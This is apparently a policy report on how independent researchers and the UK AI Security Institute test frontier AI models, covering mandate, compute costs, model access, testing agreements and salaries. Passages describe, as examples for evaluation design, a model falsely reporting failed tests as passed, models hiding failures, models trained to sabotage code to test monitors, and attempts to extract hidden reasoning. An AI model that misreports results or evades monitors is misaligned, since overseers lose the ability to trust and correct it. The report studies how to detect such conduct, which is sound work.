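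So the institute dropped less of its work than the new name suggests. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said at the time that it had focused on security from the start, and the research that survived the change largely supports this. The economic argument was not entirely new either. In the announcement, reproduced in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, Kyle presented the change as a way to help "unleash AI" and grow the economy, but DSIT's founding document from 2023, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, had already opened with AI's potential to raise growth and productivity.

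Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, raised a different concern. Her *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* focused on the partnership with the defence laboratory at a time when AI companies were selling their models for military use. She welcomed the possibility that UK AISI would examine the dangers of military use, such as models leaking sensitive training data. But she warned that superficial checks made in the name of security could clear systems before they were ready, and said that evaluation must be "insulated from industry partnerships".

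Her warning is about how independently UK AISI carries out its tests, which the new name does not settle either way. The warning does apply to UK AISI, because the institute relies on developers' goodwill and has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. There is no public evidence that it has passed a model it should have failed, but an outsider would find such evidence hard to get because the relevant tests are often secret. The new mandate gives the institute more subjects where this is the case.

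The loss of bias research has a more definite downside. Suppose a developer claims that its new model treats job applicants of every ethnic group alike. UK AISI may have the model weeks before anyone else, and staff who could test the claim in an afternoon, but bias is no longer part of its focus. Kyle's competition pays people to develop remedies, but they would normally have to wait for the release. India's programme, with a tiny fraction of the money, has funded work on reducing bias. In Britain, a university could fill the gap after release if a research council will pay.

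The narrower mandate has a fair defence, which is that universities can study bias in a released model without secret information, but very few can test whether a model would help someone build biological weapons. An institute with a hundred researchers should use them for work nobody else can do. This argument became weaker in 2026, when the government gave UK AISI a role in developing technical standards and planning for incidents. Both will compete with research for the same people.

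A government writing a new mandate could avoid some of this by defining the institute's job by its unusual access rather than by a list of dangers. The mandate might let staff test any public claim a developer makes about the safety of a model the institute already holds, including claims about bias. It might also reserve a fixed share of their time, say 10%, for questions they choose themselves. A minister could still change the mandate with a speech unless the legislature had written it into law.

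## Providing computing power

UK AISI's staff have priority access to public supercomputers. Researchers outside government have to find their own computing power, and how much they need depends on the experiment.

### What safety experiments cost

In the simplest experiments, researchers send questions to a model through the developer's paid interface, or API. The developer runs the model on its own machines and charges by the token, which is a fragment of a word. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to break into a simulated company network, an attempt that used 100 million tokens cost roughly $85.

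Measuring rare behaviour costs far more. The university team in the earlier hypothetical example needed about 15,000 runs to be fairly sure of catching a false report. Running Opus 4.6 on a set of shorter hacking tasks cost $15.17 per task. At that price, 15,000 runs would cost about $228,000.

Other experiments require a model's weights, the numbers set during training. With an open-weight model, researchers can inspect or alter its internal computations. For example, they might train the model to sabotage its own work and test whether a monitoring method detects the sabotage.

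For this they need graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about 1,000 gigabytes. Holding it in memory would take at least 11 of the chips in Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which have 96 gigabytes each. Retraining it would take several times as much memory. Running 16 such chips for four weeks uses about 10,750 GPU hours. Cloud prices vary widely, but at $3 per GPU hour this would cost about $32,000.

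Training a model from scratch lets researchers control everything it learns from. For example, they could train two models on the same text, but leave virology papers out for one of them, and compare what the models know about dangerous viruses. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. If a chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second, training a model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 83 GPU hours, which costs $250 at about $3 an hour. Using ten times the weights and ten times the text raises the cost a hundredfold, to $25,000. Increasing both tenfold again raises it to $2.5 million.

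Frontier models cost much more. Taufer and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent over $100 million developing GPT-4, which came out in 2023. A public grant can pay for small models built to answer a scientific question, but not for a copy of a developer's best model.

Researchers also use AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks, to write code and monitor experiments. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day.

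### A researcher's AI bill and a research grant

At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's AI use costs $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days. The average grant in the first round of UK AISI's Alignment Project is £450,000, which is also about $600,000. A grant holder who used as much AI at list prices would spend the whole grant in a year, with nothing left for salaries.

OpenAI's own costs are probably lower, since it runs the models itself. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) also counts some managers and infrastructure staff as researchers, so the median user may not be someone who runs experiments. On the other hand, the $600,000 covers only the use of agents, not the chips on which researchers train new models. Many of the grantees work on mathematics or economics, and the grants are not annual budgets, since UK AISI expected some projects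 to last up to two years.

The figure will also go out of date quickly. In mid-August, OpenAI's median was a little over $600 a day, or $150,000 a year. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, describes growth so fast that a funder who had budgeted for August's use would have needed four times as much money in November.

An outside team can contradict OpenAI without matching this spending, because it may only need to test one claim, while OpenAI's researchers are trying to build better models. Some of the agents' work also fails or needs help. Without assistance, the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and OpenAI's September report found that people had intervened in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. But a grant that mainly covers salaries will not let outsiders work the way company researchers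 now do. If agents speed up research as much as OpenAI believes, outside teams will take longer to find each fault while developers release models faster.

### National supercomputers

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives researchers free time on public supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. Cambridge's Dawn, with 1,024 Intel chips, was the other original machine. On 15 October 2026 UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine, in the programme's main entry route. Governments have to keep replacing machines because, as Taufer and colleagues warn, a one-time purchase of chips can leave researchers with computing power that is "plentiful but obsolete".

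The entry route, Gateway, offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, successful applicants should get access about a month after applying. The award would cover the 16-chip experiment for just under four weeks. Safety researchers can apply, since the suggested topics include algorithms that resist attack or explain their decisions. But assessors also ask how each project supports the government's industrial strategy, missions or other policy priorities.

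When there isn't enough computing time for every good proposal, UKRI chooses partly at random and gives priority to people who have not used AIRR before. Random selection makes it harder for an official to keep out an awkward project. The preference for newcomers helps small teams get started, but it hurts a team that wants to test each new model on release, because the team would have to reapply every few months with lower priority than new applicants.

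Larger projects had a separate competition in 2026. The British government's *AI open access call* (2026) offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, about 17% of what the machine could deliver in a year of uninterrupted use. Each project could request between 50,000 and 1.4 million hours. AI safety was not one of the six priority areas, but a safety team could have tried to apply under "AI for scientific discovery", which covered new algorithms and software tools.

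Applicants to this competition reviewed one another's proposals, but officials made the final allocation. Officials also kept the right to pause a project for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". This is reasonable in an emergency, but a team that planned to test a new model in the first week after its release could find the machine unavailable.

At the entry level, a company preparing a product can get more computing time than a university team. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists a Rapid Access route for small and medium-sized companies, offering them up to 20,000 GPU hours, twice the Gateway limit. The government could reserve 2% of Isambard-AI's time for safety research with little effect on other users. This would provide about 950,000 GPU hours a year, enough for 95 full Gateway awards.

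The United States has spread its public computing power across many machines. In January 2024, NSF and other agencies launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which combines time on federal supercomputers with donations from companies. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of its first priorities, so safety researchers had a clearer route to computing time than in the British competition. But Taufer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR, so researchers could not rely on it for multi-year projects.

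The European Union supplies computing power through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating countries and private partners. Its "AI factories" combine supercomputers with technical support. Germany's JUPITER, the largest of these supercomputers, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, more than four times as many as Isambard-AI. EuroHPC designed its fastest access routes for companies, and it decides on small requests within days. Scientists apply through separate calls.

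Canada announced a C$2 billion sovereign computing strategy in December 2024. It set aside up to C$1 billion for public infrastructure, up to C$700 million to encourage commercial data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller companies buy computing power. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's five-year budget equals 2.5% of the C$2 billion. A guaranteed share of the new public machines could therefore be worth more to Canadian safety researchers than a modest increase in grants.

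The table compares these programmes with the two commercial options, cloud computing bought with grant money and credits donated by companies.

| Source | Capacity | Room for safety work | Wait | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRR Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU hours per project | Eligible, with no stated share | About a month | Must support government priorities |
| AIRR open access, 2026 | Up to 8 million GPU hours in total | Not a priority area | At least 38 days after the deadline | Officials may pause access |
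| NAIRR pilot | Federal machines and company donations | An early priority; share unknown | About four months from launch to first awards | For US-based researchers |
| EuroHPC AI factories | About 24,000 chips in the largest machine | Share unknown | Days for small company requests | Separate routes for companies and scientists |
| Canada's strategy | Up to C$1 billion for public infrastructure | Share unknown | Depends on construction of new machines | Separate funds for companies and public research |
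| Cloud bought with a grant | Whatever the budget allows | All of it | Usually hours or days | The provider's commercial terms |
| Alignment Project credits | Up to £5 million from Amazon | All for alignment research | Follows the grant decision | Usable only on the donor's services |

### Cloud computing bought with grant money

A team that rents cloud computers with its own grant can usually start within days and choose the chips that suit the experiment. It also doesn't have to explain how the work supports an industrial strategy. Cloud computing is therefore the best choice for a test that has to start when a model comes out, provided the grant is large enough.

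Buying computing power on the cloud market does not make researchers fully independent of AI developers. Taufer and colleagues report that a few providers, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, control over two-thirds of the market. Google develops AI itself, and Amazon and Microsoft are major investors in Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively. But a paying customer has a contract and can move most work on open-weight models to a smaller provider with no commercial interest in a frontier model, whereas free credits can be used only with the provider that issued them.

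Computing costs are hard to forecast. A team may apply a year before it runs its main experiment, and by then find that it needs four times as many runs as planned, or that a cheaper model will do. UK AISI let Alignment Project grantees charge only for licences and access fees that were essential to the research. This rule prevents waste, but a funder that applies it strictly should also let teams request more money at short notice.

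Private funders already make such grants. BlueDot, which runs courses in AI safety, reimburses API and cloud costs for participants in its project programme and typically answers small requests within five working days. Coefficient Giving has offered rapid funding for API credits as part of a call worth about $40 million. A research council could set aside a small reserve for this and ask one official to check that each request fits a project that has already passed peer review.

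### Credits from companies

Amazon's cloud business offered Alignment Project grantees up to £5 million in credits, according to DSIT's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2025). If the fund divided the full amount equally among 60 projects, each would get about £83,000. Transformer reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources too. It is unclear whether the fund's £27 million total includes any of this support.

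Credits are useful to grantees abroad because Britain's public supercomputers are mostly closed to them. *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that projects must take place in Britain and aim to benefit it. An Alignment Project team at Stanford would normally have to rent computing power or rely on donations.

Donated credits cost a company less than their face value if it has spare capacity, so they can be a cheap way to support research. They also pay for less research than the headline amount suggests. An outside researcher who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's top users, at $23,000 a day, would spend £5 million in a little over a working year.

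Amazon said its credits would help researchers "stress test the safety of AI models", which could include work that embarrasses a developer. But Amazon has a financial interest in Anthropic, so a grantee who wanted to test Anthropic's models would have good reason to ask whether Amazon could withdraw the credits. The UK AI Security Institute says only that the fund "can offer" cloud and API credits, which does not guarantee that every project will get what it needs.

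Donors can also choose the subject of the research. When the NAIRR pilot began, OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social impact, while Anthropic offered access to its models for work on climate change. Only OpenAI's offer was aimed at research that might examine the donor's own products.

A fund could reduce a donor's influence by accepting computing credits only if the donor cannot withdraw them during a project, and by allocating them without asking the donor to approve each use. It should also keep enough cash to finish any project that tests a donor's model, since a right to keep using the credits is of little help while the team and the donor dispute what it covers.

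### What a public supercomputer cannot run

Researchers can run a model on a supercomputer only if they have its weights, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do not release the weights of their strongest models. To study one of those models, even a team with full use of Isambard-AI would have to send its questions to the developer's servers and follow the developer's rules.

The best open-weight models are fairly close behind closed ones on some tasks. UK AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, did about as well as Opus 4.6, from February 2026. On longer simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The gap of four to seven months mentioned earlier comes from these two comparisons.

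The evidence from the longer attacks is weaker because UK AISI used fewer of them, and results on hacking may not apply to other abilities. A separate UK AISI report on trends in frontier AI used outside data and gave a similar general gap of four to eight months.

The gap in hacking ability between open and closed models may already have changed. In NIST's tests on a simulated 32-step attack, the newer open-weight model Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Among closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in hacking that UK AISI had measured. UK AISI's estimate does not predict how soon open models will catch up with them.

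A delay of several months matters little to researchers studying how deception arises in models generally. They may even prefer an open-weight model, because its developer can't change or withdraw their copy during the study. They may also save money. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token attempt at the simulated attack cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the closed models on that attack.

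Even if open models were as capable as closed ones, testing them would not be enough to check a claim about a particular closed model. Two models can be equally good at hacking and differ completely in whether they hide failures from users. If a developer says that its new model never hides failures, 15,000 runs of GLM-5.2 will not show whether that is true, whatever the results.

Open-weight models can still help researchers challenge a developer's methods. Suppose a company says that its monitoring system catches any model that sabotages code, and publishes enough detail for others to rebuild the system. A university team could train an open-weight model to sabotage code and test the monitor on it. If the monitor missed most of the sabotage, the company would have to explain why it should work better on the company's own model. The explanation might be good, but the team would need access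 to that model to test it.

Public computing power gives researchers much more freedom to check developers that release their model weights, such as DeepSeek. Outsiders can test those companies' claims without asking permission and repeat the tests years later. If a government pays for supercomputers but does nothing about access to closed models, the companies that share the most will face closer scrutiny than those with the strongest models.

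## Getting access to companies' models

How closely a developer lets outsiders examine a closed model determines which of its claims they can check.

### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) separates three things a developer can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. The levels below run roughly from shallow to deep, but a team can have one without the others. For example, it might read a released model's reasoning without having seen the model before release.

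The public interface is open to almost anyone who pays. Researchers can use it to study what a model does and how often, but it is a poor way to find out what the model could do, because filters and trained refusals hide some of its abilities. Charnock and colleagues add that request limits may prevent a team from collecting enough results. Developers also retire old models, so another team may be unable to repeat a test.

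Some evaluators get a version of the model without safeguards, which has no filters and rarely refuses. Suppose a developer says its safeguards stop its model from helping with biological weapons, and the public version answers 2 of 100 dangerous questions. If the unprotected version answers 60, the safeguards are blocking most of the dangerous answers. If it also answers only 2, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer the rest, and the safeguards remain untested. A team with only the public version could not tell these cases apart. However, testing the unprotected version doesn't show how the public one behaves in ordinary use.

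Pre-release access lets evaluators check claims while the developer can still delay the launch. Evaluators often have little time. UK AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The team in the earlier coding example would have to complete 125 runs an hour, day and night, to finish 15,000 in five days. Evaluators also can't be sure that the developer will release exactly the version they tested.

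Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though developers often show the public only a summary. If the full text reads "the tests failed, but I will report success", the developer can hardly argue that the model mistook failure for success. The reasoning also helps evaluators tell whether a model could not do a task or chose not to. But a model may leave out what led to its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning does not prove that the model was honest.

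Access to a model's internals can be partial or full. With partial access, evaluators might see the probability of each possible next word. If the model has a 1-in-5,000 chance of writing "passed" instead of "failed" at a particular point in its answer, they can read that chance from a single run. With full access to the weights, they can also trace the computations behind an answer, or retrain the model to see whether it was hiding an ability. Full access lets a team best test claims about why a model behaves as it does, although the methods for interpreting internals are still unreliable.

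Some important claims are about how a company behaves, and testing its models cannot verify them. For example, a developer may say that every model passes a safety review before its own staff use it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should interview staff and see internal records, including those on how the company trains its models and makes safety decisions. The paper describes four levels of assurance and considers the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. For now, even auditors with access to internal records would therefore depend partly on the company's honesty about which records exist.

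### Voluntary agreements

Developers grant most access beyond the public interface voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues write that they usually do so through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

Britain signed memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025. They cover matters such as investment and public services as well as cooperation with UK AISI, and they describe shared intentions more than terms for testing a model. They do not specify how many days UK AISI will get with the next model, or what happens if a developer dislikes a draft report.

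The US agreements began in 2024 with OpenAI and Anthropic. By May 2026 the government had renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's AI policy, and that month it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements let CAISI evaluate models before release, assess them afterwards and do related research.

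| Term | What is public about the US agreements |
|---|---|
| Timing | Testing before and after release |
| Duration of a test | Nothing |
| Developer's review before publication | Nothing |
| Withdrawal by either side | Nothing |

The Commerce Department soon removed the section of its website announcing the three new agreements, and Transformer reported that it gave no explanation. In Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), a person familiar with the matter said that CAISSI was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on an executive order. This account suggests a dispute over who would run the testing more than an attempt to hide the terms, but it comes from one anonymous source. CAISSI was still testing models in July.

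The order, which President Trump signed in June, directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary testing framework. It did not mention CAISSI. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that developers can give government evaluators access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. Thirty days would be generous by current standards, but it is a maximum, so a developer that offered two days would apparently comply.

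The order also requires nondisclosure protections for the models. The protections could cover only trade secrets, or also an evaluator's findings. Outsiders can't tell which, because the government has not published the framework. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* states that only the participating companies will know the details.

Six companies have since gone a little further. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. The commitment is voluntary and sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet it by signing a contract on the last day. Delay would matter, since Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes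 its systems.

ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports, told Senate leaders in September that such commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The groups asked for compulsory, independent audits.

### Access by law

Several laws now require technology companies to share information with outsiders, but few give anyone the right to examine an AI model, and those that do mostly give it to officials.

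| Law or proposal | Who gets access | To what | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Documents, the model and its source code | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Researchers whom a national regulator approves | Internal data from very large platforms and search engines | October 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | Published safety plans; incident reports to the state | January 2026 |
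| New York's RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Similar to California | Due in January 2027 |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | US government evaluators | Models, before internal or external use | Mostly 18 months after becoming law |

The EU AI Act is the strongest of the laws in force. Under it, the Commission can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the company is following the rules, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU. Because the Commission can appoint independent experts, a university team could end up examining a model that its developer would rather keep closed. But the team could not start the investigation itself, and confidentiality rules would apply to what it saw.

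Developers can show that they follow the Act by signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code promises external evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't say what that means in practice, which gives developers an incentive to choose whatever is easiest to provide. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving evaluators deeper access as the stakes rise. A minor update might need only questions and answers, while a large increase in ability would justify partial access to the model's internals. Full access might be appropriate when the decision to release a model depends on the evaluation's result.

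The Digital Services Act is a better precedent for independent researchers, because a regulator decides who gets access. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can protect the data. They must also make their results public free of charge. A platform can ask for changes to a request, for instance to protect trade secrets, but the regulator makes the final decision.

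An equivalent for AI models would be harder to run, because a team studying a model's internals may need the developer's computers and engineers for months, while a social media company can often just hand researchers a dataset. Even under the act, researchers could not apply for internal data until three years after it became law.

California's law helps researchers less directly. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and describe the role of outside evaluators in assessing new models. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks, so the state's attorney general could take an interest if outside research contradicts a developer's statement. But it gives researchers no right to test anything. How much the published plans reveal will depend on how the state applies the law. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie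 Endowment, Ziosi et al. (2026) expect California's choices to affect other governments too.

The SAFE AI Act would go much further by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the evaluators would test models before companies used them internally, as well as before release. Testing before internal use matters because a developer may rely on a new model for months before the public hears of it. Two competing bills, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would leave the testing to independent verification organisations. An earlier draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), asked less of developers. One of CAISSI's main duties under it would have relied on auditors' reports and "publicly available or voluntarily provided information".

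A company would find it hard to remove evaluators who work inside it with legal backing. But they would be government employees, so an administration could keep their findings from the public. The bill is also unfinished. One sponsor, Don Beyer, said in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that they were still seeking advice on the text. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, most of it would not apply until the middle of 2028.

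### Researchers without an agreement

Most university researchers have no agreement with a developer, so they use the public interface under the same terms of service as any other customer. Those terms commonly forbid bypassing safeguards or producing harmful material, and a safety test may require both.

Developers have sometimes enforced such rules against people doing useful work. In September 2024 OpenAI sent warnings to users who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning. One of them, Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding flaws in AI systems, complained that the warning hindered his safety research. The image company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how closely its model could reproduce film stills.

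Account bans deter honest researchers more than malicious users. Someone who wants a model's help with a crime can open another account under a false name. A university team can't easily do that, and if it loses access halfway through a study, it may have to abandon the work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) therefore proposes a legal safe harbour to protect good-faith researchers from lawsuits and a technical one to protect their accounts.

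The paper acknowledges that developers would need a way to tell researchers from attackers. They could approve projects in advance, or review a suspension when a researcher appeals. Advance approval prevents interruptions, but it tells the developer who is testing the model, and the developer could then watch those accounts more closely or give them a better-behaved version. A fast appeal, preferably to someone outside the company, is probably safer for a team that hopes to contradict the developer.

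Brundage and colleagues also support a safe harbour, but only for testers who follow established good practice. Without that condition, a careless tester who caused damage might escape liability.

The EU's Code of Practice already contains something similar. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise free access for an adequate number of external evaluators after release. They also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results, provided that the evaluators protect users' data and follow the developer's procedure for disclosing flaws. This promise is valuable and covers account bans as well as lawsuits. Its main weakness is that developers set the criteria for choosing evaluators, so it would not cover a researcher they turned down.

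A government can protect safety researchers without waiting for developers to act. It could change the law so that researchers cannot be sued for breaking a website's terms during good-faith safety research. It could also buy AI services only from companies that offer researchers a safe harbour. A research council could confirm to an appeals body, at almost no cost, that a suspended researcher has a peer-reviewed grant for the work.

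### Security and the size of the team

Developers have good reasons to be careful about deeper access. More than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields helped to identify the most urgent work on AI security for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). They gave the highest importance to deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems. The paper also recommends vetting people who have access to sensitive capabilities and building special hardware to protect weights. It discloses that Irregular, which employs three of its authors and sells security assessments to AI developers, could profit from these recommendations, but the risk of theft is still real.

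Partial access can also expose companies' secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities behind a model's answers can reveal its size and structure, and that anyone who studies its filters may learn how to defeat them. An evaluator who works with several developers could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

The precautions favour large organisations because much of the cost is the same however small the team. Suppose a secure room, staff vetting and legal advice cost £300,000 a year. That would be 0.5% of UK AISI's planned £60 million budget, but more than an entire £200,000 Challenge Fund grant. State institutes also already have staff with security clearance, whereas a university group may include foreign doctoral students who would struggle to get it. A developer that has to supervise every visitor will also prefer one institute with a hundred staff to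 thirty university teams.

As a result, the deepest access goes to the bodies closest to government and to firms that depend on developers for income, while the researchers who are freest to publish get the least. Developers can avoid some of this by letting outsiders run certain tests on a model's internals through a controlled interface, without the weights leaving the company. They can also provide reading rooms for documents and accounts that expire automatically.

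A public funder could spread the fixed cost by paying for one secure facility that many teams share. Britain's Office for National Statistics already does something like this for confidential data. Accredited researchers analyse the data in a secure system, and staff check the results before releasing them. For AI models, that check should cover only secrets that could help a thief or an attacker, because a broader check could become a way to block embarrassing results.

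### Does voluntary access buy silence?

Whittaker's argument that researchers avoid findings that could make them lose access applies to state institutes too. UK AISI will want to test a developer's next model, and the developer can respond to a harsh report by offering, say, three days of testing instead of ten, without making a threat or giving a reason.

The developer also has reasons to tolerate criticism, though. If it cut off a state institute after a critical report, it would look as though it had something to hide and strengthen the case for compulsory access. It also gains little from the approval of an evaluator nobody believes. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support. A company that wanted weak scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for this, but the request may carry little risk while CAISSI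 is publishing nothing.

Bodies with access to companies' models do publish criticism, so access does not silence them completely. UK AISI has found vulnerabilities, and in 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic itself made that advice public.

The weaker claim that access makes criticism milder, later or less specific is harder to dismiss. Much of the published criticism concerns faults that the developer could fix before launch, and it often appears in the developer's own documents. When UK AISI published its first test results in 2024, it referred to the models by colours instead of names. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its 2025 report on GPT-5, a condition it said had not applied to its other reports. These examples show how a developer could influence a report without suppressing it,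 though they don't prove that anyone removed an important finding.

CAISSI's silence isn't evidence for or against company influence, because the Trump administration ordered it to stop publishing its assessments. Companies could still have an indirect influence. According to ABC News, officials recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that its findings could be toned down in deference to the industry.

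Better evidence would come from tracking whether an evaluator's access changes after it criticises a developer. An institute could record how many days it received with each model and how deep the access was. If access repeatedly shrank after critical reports but not after favourable ones, the incentive argument would look strong. A single case would mean little, since the developer might have been in a hurry.

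Comparing an institute's findings with those of outsiders is less reliable. Once a model is public, thousands of people with no deadline will look for faults, so they will find some that an honest institute missed in a week of testing.

The most useful record would include unpublished results. Suppose an institute registered every test before running it, and an auditor with security clearance later checked what happened to the results. If the institute had published 25 of its 30 harmless results but only 3 of its 10 embarrassing ones, someone would have to explain the difference. Danger to the public might explain part of it, because a report on how to defeat a safeguard can help attackers. The auditor could test this by checking whether the institute had also withheld embarrassing results that would not help an attacker.

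## Hiring researchers and keeping them

UK AISI pays its most senior researchers £145,000 a year. Anthropic offers at least £260,000 for similar work in the same city, plus shares in the company.

### What each employer pays

Those figures come from job adverts, which are the best public evidence on pay. The AI Security Institute's *Control Red Team* and Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* both describe London jobs in AI control, which means building and testing safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. For other employers, the table uses the most similar adverts available: METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, the Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer*, Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* and two posts at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute. METR, the Center for AI Safety and Resolution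 are American non-profits.

| Employer | Advertised salary | In dollars, at $1.34 to the pound |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, London | £65,000 to £145,000 | $87,000 to $194,000 |
| Anthropic, London | £260,000 to £370,000 | $348,000 to $496,000 |
| Anthropic, San Francisco | $350,000 to $500,000 | Same |
| Alan Turing Institute, 12-month contract | £45,505 to £51,241 | $61,000 to $69,000 |
| Alan Turing Institute, permanent post on language models | £96,000 to £115,000 | $129,000 to $154,000 |
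| METR | $250,000 to $450,000, or more for exceptional people | Same |
| Resolution, Berkeley | $236,000 to $930,000, with most recruits on $236,000 or $346,000 | Same |
| Center for AI Safety | $140,000 to $200,000 | Same |

The Turing Institute's lower salary figure is roughly what British universities pay researchers a few years after a PhD. The 12-month contract is at least as much of a problem as the salary, because whoever holds it will be applying for their next job within about six months.

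UK AISI's pension narrows the pay gap with Anthropic a little. The institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, or about £21,600 for someone on £145,000. Even with the pension, the total is more than £90,000 below Anthropic's minimum salary. The gap is also growing. Anthropic previously advertised the London job at £250,000 to £270,000, and the top of its range has since risen by £100,000. UK AISI's lowest research level still pays the £65,000 to £75,000 listed in an earlier advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*.

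Salaries probably make up less than half of what Anthropic spends on its staff. Hale (2026), in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*, puts this spending at more than $100,000 per person per month, or $1.2 million a year. That is over twice the highest salary in the San Francisco advert, and shares presumably account for much of the difference.

Anthropic listed on the stock market on 19 November 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that employees' shares and options were worth close to $250 billion at the offer price. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the average at over $40 million per employee. Early hires pull that average up, and a researcher who joins now will receive shares at today's price, so these figures are a poor guide to what a new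 recruit can expect.

Leaving an AI company can cost researchers money, because staff usually have to stay for a set time before their shares vest and they own them outright. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned over safety concerns two months before any of his shares would have vested. He said he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. That makes his criticism more credible, but a government can't expect many recruits to make the same sacrifice.

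Some non-profits have closed most of the salary gap, though they cannot offer shares. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs". Resolution's lowest salary in Berkeley is higher than UK AISI's highest. Resolution's remote staff earn less. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* lists their lowest salary as $141,000 (about £105,000), which is halfway up UK AISI's pay scale.

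A state institute could afford to do the same for a few people. Raising 20 senior researchers from £145,000 to £260,000 would cost £2.3 million a year before payroll taxes, less than 4% of UK AISI's planned budget. It would be harder to defend those salaries to the rest of the civil service, where most people earn far less.

### How governments pay more

UK AISI already pays more than normal civil-service rates. It keeps its research jobs outside the government's pay framework for digital specialists and adds a "technical talent allowance" to an ordinary base salary. At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The level below has the same base, so promotion to the top raises only the allowance. The AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* describes the allowance as part of normal pay, which staff can spend as they like.

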